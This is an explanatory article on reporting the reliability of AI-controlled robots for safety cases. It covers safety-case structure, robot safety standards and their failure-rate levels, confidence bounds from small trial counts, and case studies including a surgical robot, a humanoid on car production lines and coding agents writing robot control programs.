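# Reporting the reliability of AI-controlled robots for safety cases

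## What is a safety case, and what must it say about a robot?

An embodied AI system is an AI system that controls a physical body, usually a robot. A learned program, called the policy, turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. Developers mostly report a policy's performance as a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reached the goal of its task. Anyone deciding whether the robot may work within reach of people also needs to know the chance that it hurts someone. That figure belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

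In a hypothetical care home, a robot arm hands cups of tea to residents. It delivers the cup in 96 of 100 trials, and one hand-over in 10,000 injures the resident. At 40 hand-overs a day, the arm would fail to deliver one or two cups a day, which a carer would have to fetch, and it would injure somebody about every eight months. Nobody could calculate the injury rate from the success rate, and the 100 trials would most likely have passed without an injury.

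### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe, for which use and where. The evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. The method is older than AI. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose rules require a safety case.

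*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety outright from those that hold only under specific constraints. A claim about the tea-serving arm needs constraints, for example that the arm is acceptably safe when it hands lukewarm drinks to seated adult residents in the dining room while a carer is present. A small safety case would then divide this claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence.

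| Narrower claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The developers know the ways in which a hand-over can hurt someone | A hazard analysis that carers and an independent engineer have reviewed |
| The policy seldom moves the arm into a resident | Counts from hand-over trials, with a record of the conditions |
| When it does, a separate protective stop limits the force of the contact | Force measurements, and failure data for the parts of the stop |
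| The arm stays safe when conditions change, for instance when a child visits | Tests in which the arm has to notice the change and withdraw |

The argument joining these rows is roughly that the policy rarely errs, the stop catches most of its errors, and injuries therefore stay below the limit that the home has accepted. This assumes that the policy and the stop rarely fail together. If they rely on the same camera, a loose sleeve that hides the resident's wrist can make both fail at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes more generally that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. A good safety case states such assumptions explicitly so that a reviewer can challenge them.

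### The York guidance: SACE, AMLAS and BIG

Researchers at the University of York have written much of the detailed guidance on safety cases for autonomous machines. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the complete machine. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside the operating context that the developers have defined and outside it.

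SACE has eight stages. Developers

- define the operating context;
- identify hazardous scenarios;
- set rules of behaviour that would keep those scenarios from causing harm;
- break the rules down into requirements on the parts of the system;
- justify the design;
- look for failures that the design itself introduces;
- plan for operation outside the context;
- verify that the system meets its requirements.

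A safety case should describe the robot's context in enough detail that broad categories don't hide hazards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose developers list "doors" among the things it will encounter, and so overlook that some sensors cannot detect translucent doors. For the tea-serving arm, "residents" would be too broad if some of them have a tremor and others cannot pull a hand away.

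A hazardous scenario in SACE combines what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, a robot arm is extending a cup, a resident's forearm lies across its path, and the arm keeps its course and speed. The scenario leaves out how the machine represents the forearm, because a wrong representation is only a possible cause. An observer can therefore count these events to estimate a rate without knowing what happened inside the policy.

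SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, and Hawkins and colleagues show that this is hard to define. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. The guidance also notes that the people who accept a risk often don't bear it themselves. In the care home, the resident bears the risk and probably had no say in the design.

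AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component. Its six stages address scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification, and deployment in the larger system. Paterson and colleagues state that assuring a component's safety differs from making claims about its reliability or performance, because safety depends on the surrounding system and the hazards present. Their worked example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car, shows where a reliability figure still fits in the safety argument.

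The example begins with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs on those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the engineers then consider how the car's decision software combines them. They arrive at a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and errors of position to 1.2 metres. Finally they turn all three into one threshold for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, to hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. (Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false alarms and misplaced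 outlines.)

A safety case therefore uses a figure twice, once as a target derived from the acceptable risk and once as a measurement from tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also describes deriving requirements for components from a system's safety targets. Each conversion between units in that process depends on an assumption. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would allow up to 18 phantom stop signs a minute if the decision software did not filter them. If a detector misses an object in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is about 3 in 10 million. In fog the misses are not independent, because the fog affects all five frames.

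Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, not for generative AI such as large language models. Many robot policies now build on large vision-language models. Their developers can follow its six stages, but they will find less help with the thresholds.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a wider structure called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). It brings ethics, safety engineering for the whole system and assurance of the AI into one safety case, so the question of who bears the risk can be settled there too. Hawkins and McDermid (2026), in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, present BIG to industry, with autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots among their examples. The usual industrial practice of stopping a machine when in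 doubt is less suitable for humanoids, because stopping at once can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*). A safety case for a humanoid therefore has to justify what the robot does instead of stopping.

### Task failure, hazardous event, dangerous failure and injury

Everyday language calls all of these "failures", and a count that mixes them is useless in a safety case.

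| Term | Meaning | With the tea-serving arm |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | An operation that does not reach its goal, whether or not anyone was at risk | The gripper closes beside the cup, which stays on the tray |
| Hazardous event | Robot behaviour that injures someone or could have done so, whether or not the task succeeded | The arm sweeps through the place where the resident's wrist was a moment ago |
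| Dangerous failure | A failure that leaves a safety function, such as a protective stop, unable to protect people | The force sensor behind the protective stop is stuck at zero |
| Injury | Physical harm to a person | A bruised or broken wrist |

A dangerous failure can go unnoticed for weeks as long as the arm never touches anyone, and a hazardous event can happen while every component works as intended. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, distinguishes functional safety from behavioural safety. Functional safety, which developed with industrial robots, is about component failures, such as the stuck sensor. Behavioural safety is about unsafe decisions in open surroundings that the robot only partly observes, for example when a policy moves the arm into a resident's forearm.

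Whether a hazardous event ends in injury depends heavily on the person. Hawkins and colleagues describe a mobile robot that fails to detect someone in its path. The collision may bruise an adult but break a small child's bones. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says the factors that determine severity include the shape of the contact, the part of the body and the person's capacity to recoil, which is small for a frail resident in a wheelchair. For household robots that break down, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) therefore assess in *Failing Gracefully* both how probable a harmful interaction is during the failure and how severe its outcome would be.

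A robot can fail its task without hurting anyone, as when the arm never picks up the cup. It can also complete the task unsafely. If the arm hits someone's wrist before delivering the cup, a success rate counts that run the same as a gentle delivery. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe non-success or unsafe non-success. It also reports how often the robot engaged with the relevant objects, because a robot that does nothing will score many safe non-successes.

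Dangerous success is common in such tests. In *SafeStage* (2026), which checks safety before, during and after a manipulation task, 23.90% of all runs completed the task but broke its safety requirement. These runs made up 70.84% of the successful ones. Other benchmarks show a smaller problem. In *RoboPRO* (2026), some otherwise successful runs in cluttered scenes involved unsafe contact, so all three models tested had a lower success rate when safety was counted. The gap between the success rates with and without safety depends on what the designers count as unsafe. None of these percentages is an injury rate, because a robot can break a safety rule without injuring anyone, for example by hitting a shelf while moving a drink or by leaving an object unsteady.

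Success rates are still relevant to safety, however. *SafeManip* (2026) measured how often robots broke a safety rule in situations where one applied. The rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones, so a policy that fails less often may well be safer too. But even in successful runs, robots still broke a rule in 0.7% to 4.1% of such situations, and a safety case has to count those violations directly.

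### Units, conditions and confidence

Rates of hazardous events are commonly given per operation, per hour or per demand. A rate per operation suits the care home, whose manager knows how many cups the arm hands over. A rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously, and robot safety standards use it to grade safety functions. A rate per demand is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed.

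Suppose the policy puts the arm on course for a resident's wrist once in 50 hand-overs, and the protective stop fails on one demand in 1,000. An unprotected collision then happens once in 50,000 hand-overs, provided the stop is no more likely to fail when the policy errs. At four hand-overs an hour, that is once in 12,500 hours. If the home leaves the arm switched on all evening without doing more hand-overs, the rate per hour falls, although each hand-over is as dangerous as before. Converting a rate from one unit to another requires a record of exposure, which is the number of operations or hours over which somebody counted the events.

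The choice of unit can also change how bad a policy looks. On one collection of household tasks, *SafeManip* found that 29% to 42% of runs, depending on the policy, broke at least one safety rule. A long run with many risky situations can easily contain a violation even when the risk in each situation is small. A robot that breaks a rule in a third of its runs may therefore do so in only a few per cent of risky situations.

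The rate also applies only to specific operating conditions: the people, places, objects and uses the robot will meet in service, and how often it will meet each. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* says a safety claim should specify the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds the system's configuration. Trials with healthy young volunteers in a laboratory give a rate for those conditions only. If the arm performs worse when the user has a tremor, and one resident in five has one, the rate in the home will be worse.

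A safety case also needs an upper confidence bound on the injury rate, which is the highest rate still compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. The observed rate isn't enough, because no injuries in 100 hand-overs and none in 100,000 both give a rate of zero, though the second is much stronger evidence that injuries are rare. For the tea-serving arm, a usable statement would be that, with 95% confidence, this version of the policy on this arm injures a resident in fewer than one hand-over in 10,000 when it serves lukewarm drinks to seated adults in the dining room with a carer present.

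## What failure rates do robot safety standards require?

The standards for industrial robots limit how often a safety function, such as a protective stop, may become unable to protect people. They set no limit on injuries per operation or per hour. For many safety functions, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Manufacturers calculate the failure rate from component data, because a direct test would take millions of hours.

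### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

ISO 13849-1 is the general standard for the parts of a machine's controls that protect people. It grades safety functions into performance levels from a to e, each with its own range of PFH, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition calls PFH an average frequency, but this change has no technical effect, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

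IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, use safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. The ranges below come from DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) and *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
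| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which the machinery standards don't use. The UK's safety regulator, HSE, does not accept claims below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for systems that work continuously or under frequent demand.

Engineers calculate a PFH from each component's average time to a dangerous failure and the share of dangerous faults that automatic checks detect. They also consider whether a second channel can take over and whether one cause could disable both channels. A single component that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has a PFH of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which meets only level c. Level d therefore usually needs automatic checks, a second channel or both.

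Most safety functions run through a sensor, a logic unit and a drive, and Schneider Electric explains that a function's PFH is the sum of its parts' PFH values. If the three parts of a protective stop have PFH values of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷, each part meets level d, but the whole stop has a PFH of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and only reaches level c.

### How a hazard leads to a required level

ISO 13849-1 includes a procedure called the risk graph for choosing the level that a safety function needs. In effect, the designer starts at level a and goes up

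- two levels if the injury would be serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal;
- one level if people are exposed to the hazard often or for long periods;
- one level if they could scarcely avoid the harm.

Exposure counts as frequent when people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than 5% of the operating time there. The 2023 edition gives more guidance on judging whether harm is avoidable. Harm counts as scarcely avoidable if the danger arises too fast, the person has no room to escape, or the person cannot perceive the danger. According to ZVEI's account of the draft, a part moving at more than 1,000 mm/s is too fast and one moving at 250 mm/s or less is slow. Unskilled users and complicated work count against avoidability only when combined with other unfavourable factors.

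DGUV works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The knife can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it in every cycle, and it drops too fast to dodge. The guillotine's safety functions therefore need level e.

The tea-serving arm in the care home would probably need level e as well. It could break a wrist, and IEC 62061 classes broken limbs as irreversible injuries. At four hand-overs an hour, exposure exceeds one twentieth of the time if each hand-over lasts more than 45 seconds. Some residents also cannot pull a hand away.

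The reliability of the learned policy can affect the required level in only one way. A designer may lower the level by one grade if a hazardous event is unlikely, and the evidence can include the reliability of the machine's ordinary controls, which on this arm means the policy. Even an excellent policy would lower the requirement on the arm's protective stop only from e to d. The 2023 edition assumes by default that the event will happen, so designers have to justify and document any reduction. A good accident record doesn't always justify one. Accidents with paper guillotines are rare, but DGUV allows no reduction because comparable machines already have level e protection.

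Under IEC 62061, the designer adds up scores for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and avoidability. A table then gives the SIL for that sum and the severity of the injury, which is scored from 1 (first aid) to 4 (death, or loss of an eye or arm).

Neither procedure starts from a tolerable number of injuries, so a safety case cannot derive an accepted injury rate from "level d". IEC 61508 also allows a quantified approach. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* describes the designer deciding what rate of hazardous events is tolerable, then requiring a PFH low enough to achieve it. This approach suits a safety case better than either procedure, and resembles how Paterson and colleagues derive the requirement for their stop-sign detector.

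### What ISO 10218:2025 requires of an industrial robot

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding equipment. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025.

The 2011 edition of part 1 required level d with a two-channel structure called category 3, or an equivalent SIL 2 design. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, list three routes that the new edition accepts for most robots:

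- level d with a category 3 structure, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function;
- SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, for a service life of at least 20 years;
- level d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, without a required structure.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, lists the same routes from the draft but mentions only SIL 2 for the third.

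The figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ comes from years of debate over whether robots must have two redundant channels, which a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices recalls in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. A single channel can reach this PFH if it runs for 62 years on average before a dangerous failure and its automatic checks catch 90% of dangerous faults. A two-channel design whose checks catch only 60% needs an average of about 43 years. The limit therefore holds a single-channel design to roughly the standard of a reasonable two-channel one, and the committee did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries.

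Part 2 lists the safety functions of a robot application, with a default level for each. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces four of them:

| Safety function | What it has to do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that the protective devices are meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
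| Enabling function (required under certain conditions) | Trigger a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can depart from a default level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The standard's own contents list, in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), marks the annex with these levels as normative, so the annex is part of the requirements. IBF Solutions describes it as informative, which would make it only guidance.

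Small, weak robots face a lower requirement. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg. Its safety functions need only level b, which allows a PFH up to 23 times the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ limit. The robot must be incapable of exceeding the mass, speed and force limits even without its safety functions, so no command from a learned policy could make it exceed them.

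Ferraro and colleagues warn companies that build applications around Class I robots not to rely on level b for high-risk work. Even a slow, weak arm can be dangerous if it holds a welding torch. If a stop depends on both the robot (level b) and the gripper (level c), and the PFH values are unknown, the combination reaches level b at most. For high-risk work, the company would have to add its own protection or obtain a robot with better safety functions.

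### Converting failures per hour into failures per operation

For a robot that performs 24 operations an hour, a PFH of 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per operation, or one in 24 million. The tea-serving arm makes four hand-overs an hour, so the same protective stop would fail once in 4 million hand-overs.

A fleet shows more clearly what these small numbers mean. If 1,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, they accumulate 2 million hours. With one safety function per robot at the upper limit of its level, the fleet would have

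- 20 dangerous failures a year at level b;
- two a year at level d;
- about 0.9 a year at a PFH of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷;
- one every five years at level e.

The more often the robot needs the stop, the sooner a dangerous failure leads to a collision. With one demand in 50 hand-overs, as in the earlier example, and 40 hand-overs a day, the tea-serving arm needs its stop almost daily. If the force sensor gets stuck at zero and no automatic check detects it, a collision will probably follow within a few days. When demands are this frequent, the rate of dangerous failures is nearly equal to the rate of unprotected collisions, and Omron treats them as equal in this mode of operation.

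A better policy may therefore help less than expected. If it erred one-tenth as often, the collision after a sensor failure would come after about two weeks instead of a day or two, unless someone found the fault first. Regular sensor checks would make the better policy much more useful, because staff would have time to repair the stop before it was needed.

In the same example, a stop that fails on one demand in 1,000 leads to 8 × 10⁻⁵ unprotected collisions per hour. If each failed demand counts as a dangerous failure, the stop is in level a and would have to fail at most one-eightieth as often to reach level d.

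### Why the calculation doesn't fit a learned policy

A PFH describes a safety function, not the policy controlling the robot, so the tea-serving arm could have a level e protective stop even if its policy repeatedly reached for residents' wrists. The PFH also leaves out injuries that occur while the stop works as designed, for example because its designers chose a force limit that suits healthy adults but is too high for someone with brittle bones. It doesn't measure how severe any injury would be.

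The PFH method is for random hardware failures, so engineers cannot simply use it to calculate a second PFH for the policy. Components wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can estimate from many similar parts. Two separate sensors seldom break in the same hour, so a second channel greatly reduces the risk.

Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design, manufacture or use of a system, and people can remove them only by changing one of those. DGUV points out that low calculated failure rates don't help against such failures. In its example, one surge in the power supply can disable both standard controllers in a two-channel design. The committee member writing in ELE Times considers systematic failures a greater concern than random hardware failures in complex technology, and objected to mandatory redundancy partly for that reason.

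A learned policy's errors are mostly systematic in this sense. If the policy mistakes a pale sleeve for the tablecloth, it may do so whenever the same sleeve appears in the same light. A second copy of the policy would make the same mistake. The hourly rate of such errors depends on the care home as well as the policy, for example on how many residents wear pale sleeves, so it can't be looked up in a table of component data.

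For ordinary safety software, ISO 13849-1 sets no failure rate. Developers write a specification, turn it into a design and then into code, and check each step with reviews and tests that become stricter at higher performance levels. This process also fits a learned policy poorly, because the policy's behaviour comes from training data and a reviewer cannot read its parameters to confirm that it will always avoid a person's forearm.

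The software section of the standard's 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for AI, according to DGUV. TÜV Rheinland says that developers may use AI in the safety-related parts of a control system, but that the standard sets no requirements specific to it. An ISO technical report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, applies only to systems that act within specified limits. It also excludes safety-related sensors and controls that use AI, according to a summary by AI Standards Hub (2021).

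ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, goes further. It describes methods and risk factors for three uses of AI:

- AI works inside a safety function, as when a learned camera system detects a resident's hand and triggers the stop.
- Conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that an AI controls, as when a force sensor and a brake limit what the policy can do.
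- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The PFH calculation remains valid for conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled robot, as long as the force sensor and brake don't depend on anything the policy can disturb. If the safety function includes a learned camera system, the calculation would cover the camera's electronics but not the chance that the network fails to detect a hand, so the safety case would need separate evidence for that. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no failure rate that a learned component must meet.

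### Which robots the standards cover

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories, where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and robots that lift or carry people.

The tea-serving arm and a robot that draws blood are therefore not covered. A robot that sorts blood samples may be, because BSI's text does not count laboratory automation as medical use. Developers of excluded robots can still use level d as a benchmark, but it is meant for trained adults and, as the risk graph showed, may well be too low for children, patients or frail residents. Developers have to explain in their safety case why it is enough for these users.

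ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the standard for personal care robots, such as mobile servant robots in the home. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots generally.

ISO 25785-1, a standard in development, will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, including humanoids and four-legged robots. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that work on it was approved in May 2025 and that publication was planned for about May 2028. Until then, the default levels of ISO 10218 are a poor guide for these robots, because a protective stop that cuts the power can make them fall.

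In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 gained this status under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, as IBF Solutions reports. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Directive from 20 January 2027, and the committee member in ELE Times did not know whether ISO 10218 would need another update to match it. In the United States, ANSI lists a 2025 edition of the national robot safety standard, R15.06, that incorporates the changes in ISO 10218.

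## What does a success rate from a demonstration show?

Tables of component data don't list error rates for learned policies, so developers have to estimate them from trials. Most published trials are demonstrations, in which a robot performs one task between a handful and a few hundred times. Developers can use the results to estimate an upper limit on the robot's failure rate at that task, though the limit is loose when there are few trials. The results give much less information about how often the robot does something dangerous.

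### The upper bound when no trial has failed

Suppose a robot succeeds in all n of its trials. If it fails each operation with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which the chance of the run has fallen to a chosen small number α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, and so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

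For 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. A robot with that failure rate would complete 100 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, and a worse robot would do so less often. The 95% describes the method rather than this robot, because testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true failure rate in at most 5% of their test series.

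Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Trials, all successful | Exact 95% bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

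The rule is always slightly too pessimistic, and it is useless for a handful of trials. It applies only to 95% confidence (for 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6) and only when no trial has failed. One failure in 100 trials raises the exact bound to 4.7%, and four failures raise it to 8.9%. Even after 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in about 330 operations, whereas many safety functions are allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a million hours.

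All these bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is the chance that the bound is too low. Researchers often publish a two-sided 95% interval instead, which also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit is therefore higher, at about 3.7/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the two-sided upper limit is 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for the one-sided bound. A safety case normally needs only the one-sided bound, because it does no harm if the robot is safer than its developers claimed.

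### SRT-H: eight successes on eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues tested a surgical robot system on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The system performed one 17-step phase of a gallbladder removal, in which it had to find and grip the right duct and artery, then clip and cut them. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes how SRT-H uses two learned models to control a da Vinci, a common surgical robot that surgeons normally operate by hand. Every three seconds, one model, the planner, processes the five latest images from the endoscope and issues an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The other model converts the instruction into about two seconds of arm movement. Both models learned from about 17 hours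 of recordings of people operating on specimens from 34 pigs.

With eight successes in eight trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. A system that failed in 31% of its operations would still complete eight in a row about once in 20 attempts. Counting steps instead of operations leads to the same bound. The robot completed 136 steps in a row, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per step. But an operation needs all 17 steps to succeed, and a 2.2% chance of failure at each step gives a 31% chance of failure per operation.

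Lead author Ji Woong Kim concluded that "AI models can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy" (quoted in The Robot Report, *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal*, 2025). Eight operations are too few to show that the failure rate is as low as a hospital would be likely to require. They do support co-author Axel Krieger's more modest description of the work as a proof of concept.

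The robot also made mistakes while achieving its perfect score. It corrected itself about six times per operation, or nearly 50 times over the series, according to ZME Science. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* mentions that it recovered after initially missing some instrument placements. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, but when a correction was necessary, it picked the right one of 18 possible corrections only 70% of the time. The system probably succeeded partly because it had time to try again.

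What the instrument touched before each correction matters for a safety case. A clip applier in the wrong place on a removed organ may delay the procedure by a few seconds, but in a patient it could injure a bile duct or an artery, and a later correction would not undo the injury.

The bound of 31% applies only to the conditions of the trials. The researchers did not test the system in a living body, where bleeding can hide the tissue and breathing moves it. According to The Robot Report, they did change the robot's starting position and add dyes that looked like blood. But dye only changes how the tissue looks, while a cut artery keeps bleeding until someone stops it. The trials also did not cover the rest of the gallbladder removal.

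In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had modified the robot's instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting anything, so that the surgeon could use the same specimens. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about which of the two would injure fewer patients.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5: 96% success on Mercedes-Benz lines

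In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, running the model, had worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot.

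Neither Infobae nor UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives the number of trials, which affects how precise the reported success rate is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of task failure would be about 18%, compared with about 5% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

The two reports also don't define a success. Suppose the robot places a bracket every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. If the 96% refers to brackets, about 38 placements fail per shift, or one every 12 or 13 minutes. If it refers to complete trays of ten, about four trays per shift contain an error, and the robot places more than 99.5% of brackets correctly. DeepMind says that the robot filled gaps in the trays by itself, so some of its successes may include errors that it later corrected.

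A production manager could use these figures to decide how many people are needed to check the trays, but they don't measure how often hazardous events occur. The robot might have left the bracket in the bin in all 38 failures, or it might have dropped one on someone's foot. It could also have swung an arm past a worker's head during any of the 922 successful placements.

Infobae reports that in DeepMind's evaluations, a method that checks the robot's reasoning as it acts increased safe completion of tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the starting values, these increases don't show how often the robot completed tasks safely. If the increase is relative, 43% could mean an improvement from 30% to 43% or from 65% to 93%. The figures also don't show how the remaining runs ended, for example in a harmless refusal to move or in a collision.

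### "Compile Once, Run Cheap": equal success, unequal safety

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, counted task success and safety problems separately, so their results show how far the two can diverge. They had AI coding agents write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot. The seven tasks included stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and placing a phone on a stand, usually on a cluttered table. The programs are ordinary code, not learned policies, but the same statistics apply to testing both.

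An agent first wrote two drafts of a program. The researchers ran both on a fixed set of table layouts and kept the better one, which the agent could then repair over several rounds. Next they froze the program and drew 100 new layouts for an exam. To pass, the program had to succeed on at least 95 of them without a single safety abort. (It also had to be fast enough and no worse than its earlier versions, but no program written by the main agent failed on those grounds.)

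A safety abort stops the run when the robot or an object leaves its permitted limits. Across the 25 exams in the main series, all 75 aborts involved objects. The robot pushed 61 out of the workspace and dropped 14 below the level of the table.

Claude Code, the main agent, produced 20 programs for the exam. Twelve completed the task on at least 95 of the 100 layouts, but only seven of those passed. The other five, which succeeded on 95 to 97 layouts, failed only because of safety aborts.

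Bai and colleagues then ran four of these five programs on 300 further layouts each:

| Program | Aborts in the exam (100 runs) | Success in 300 further runs | Aborts in 300 further runs | Two-sided 95% interval for the abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on stand | 1 | 96.7% | 0 | 0 to 1.2% |
| Hanging mug | 1 | 96.7% | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Two bowls, version A | 4 | 96.0% | 8 | 1.2% to 5.2% |
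| Two bowls, version B | 2 | 96.0% | 11 | 1.8% to 6.5% |

The success rates of these programs did not differ meaningfully, but in 300 runs each, one program never aborted and another aborted 3.7% of the time. Abort rates differed even more between tasks. A program for placing a pair of shoes and a program for stacking three bowls each succeeded on 78 of their 100 exam layouts, but the shoe program had no aborts and the bowl program had 16.

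Success and safety were somewhat related, however. Among the six programs that Claude Code wrote for stacking three bowls in the main series, the one with 78 successes had 16 aborts and the one with 95 had three. *SafeManip* similarly found that robots break safety rules more often in failed runs.

The exam was too short to separate safe programs from unsafe ones. A program that aborts in 1% of runs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without an abort. The chance is 13% at an abort rate of 2%, and 5% at 3%. The phone-stand program in the table failed its exam because of one abort and then had none in 300 runs, so that abort was probably bad luck. A different program for stacking two bowls passed with no aborts, and then had one in only 50 further runs.

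Bai and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed more evidence during development. For the three-bowl task, they increased the number of usable layouts from 43 to 128, enough that a 3% abort rate would produce about four aborts. In three new attempts, Claude Code received reports of the aborts after every round. It reduced them from 36 to four in one attempt but never eliminated them, and the final programs had eight, five and three aborts in their exams.

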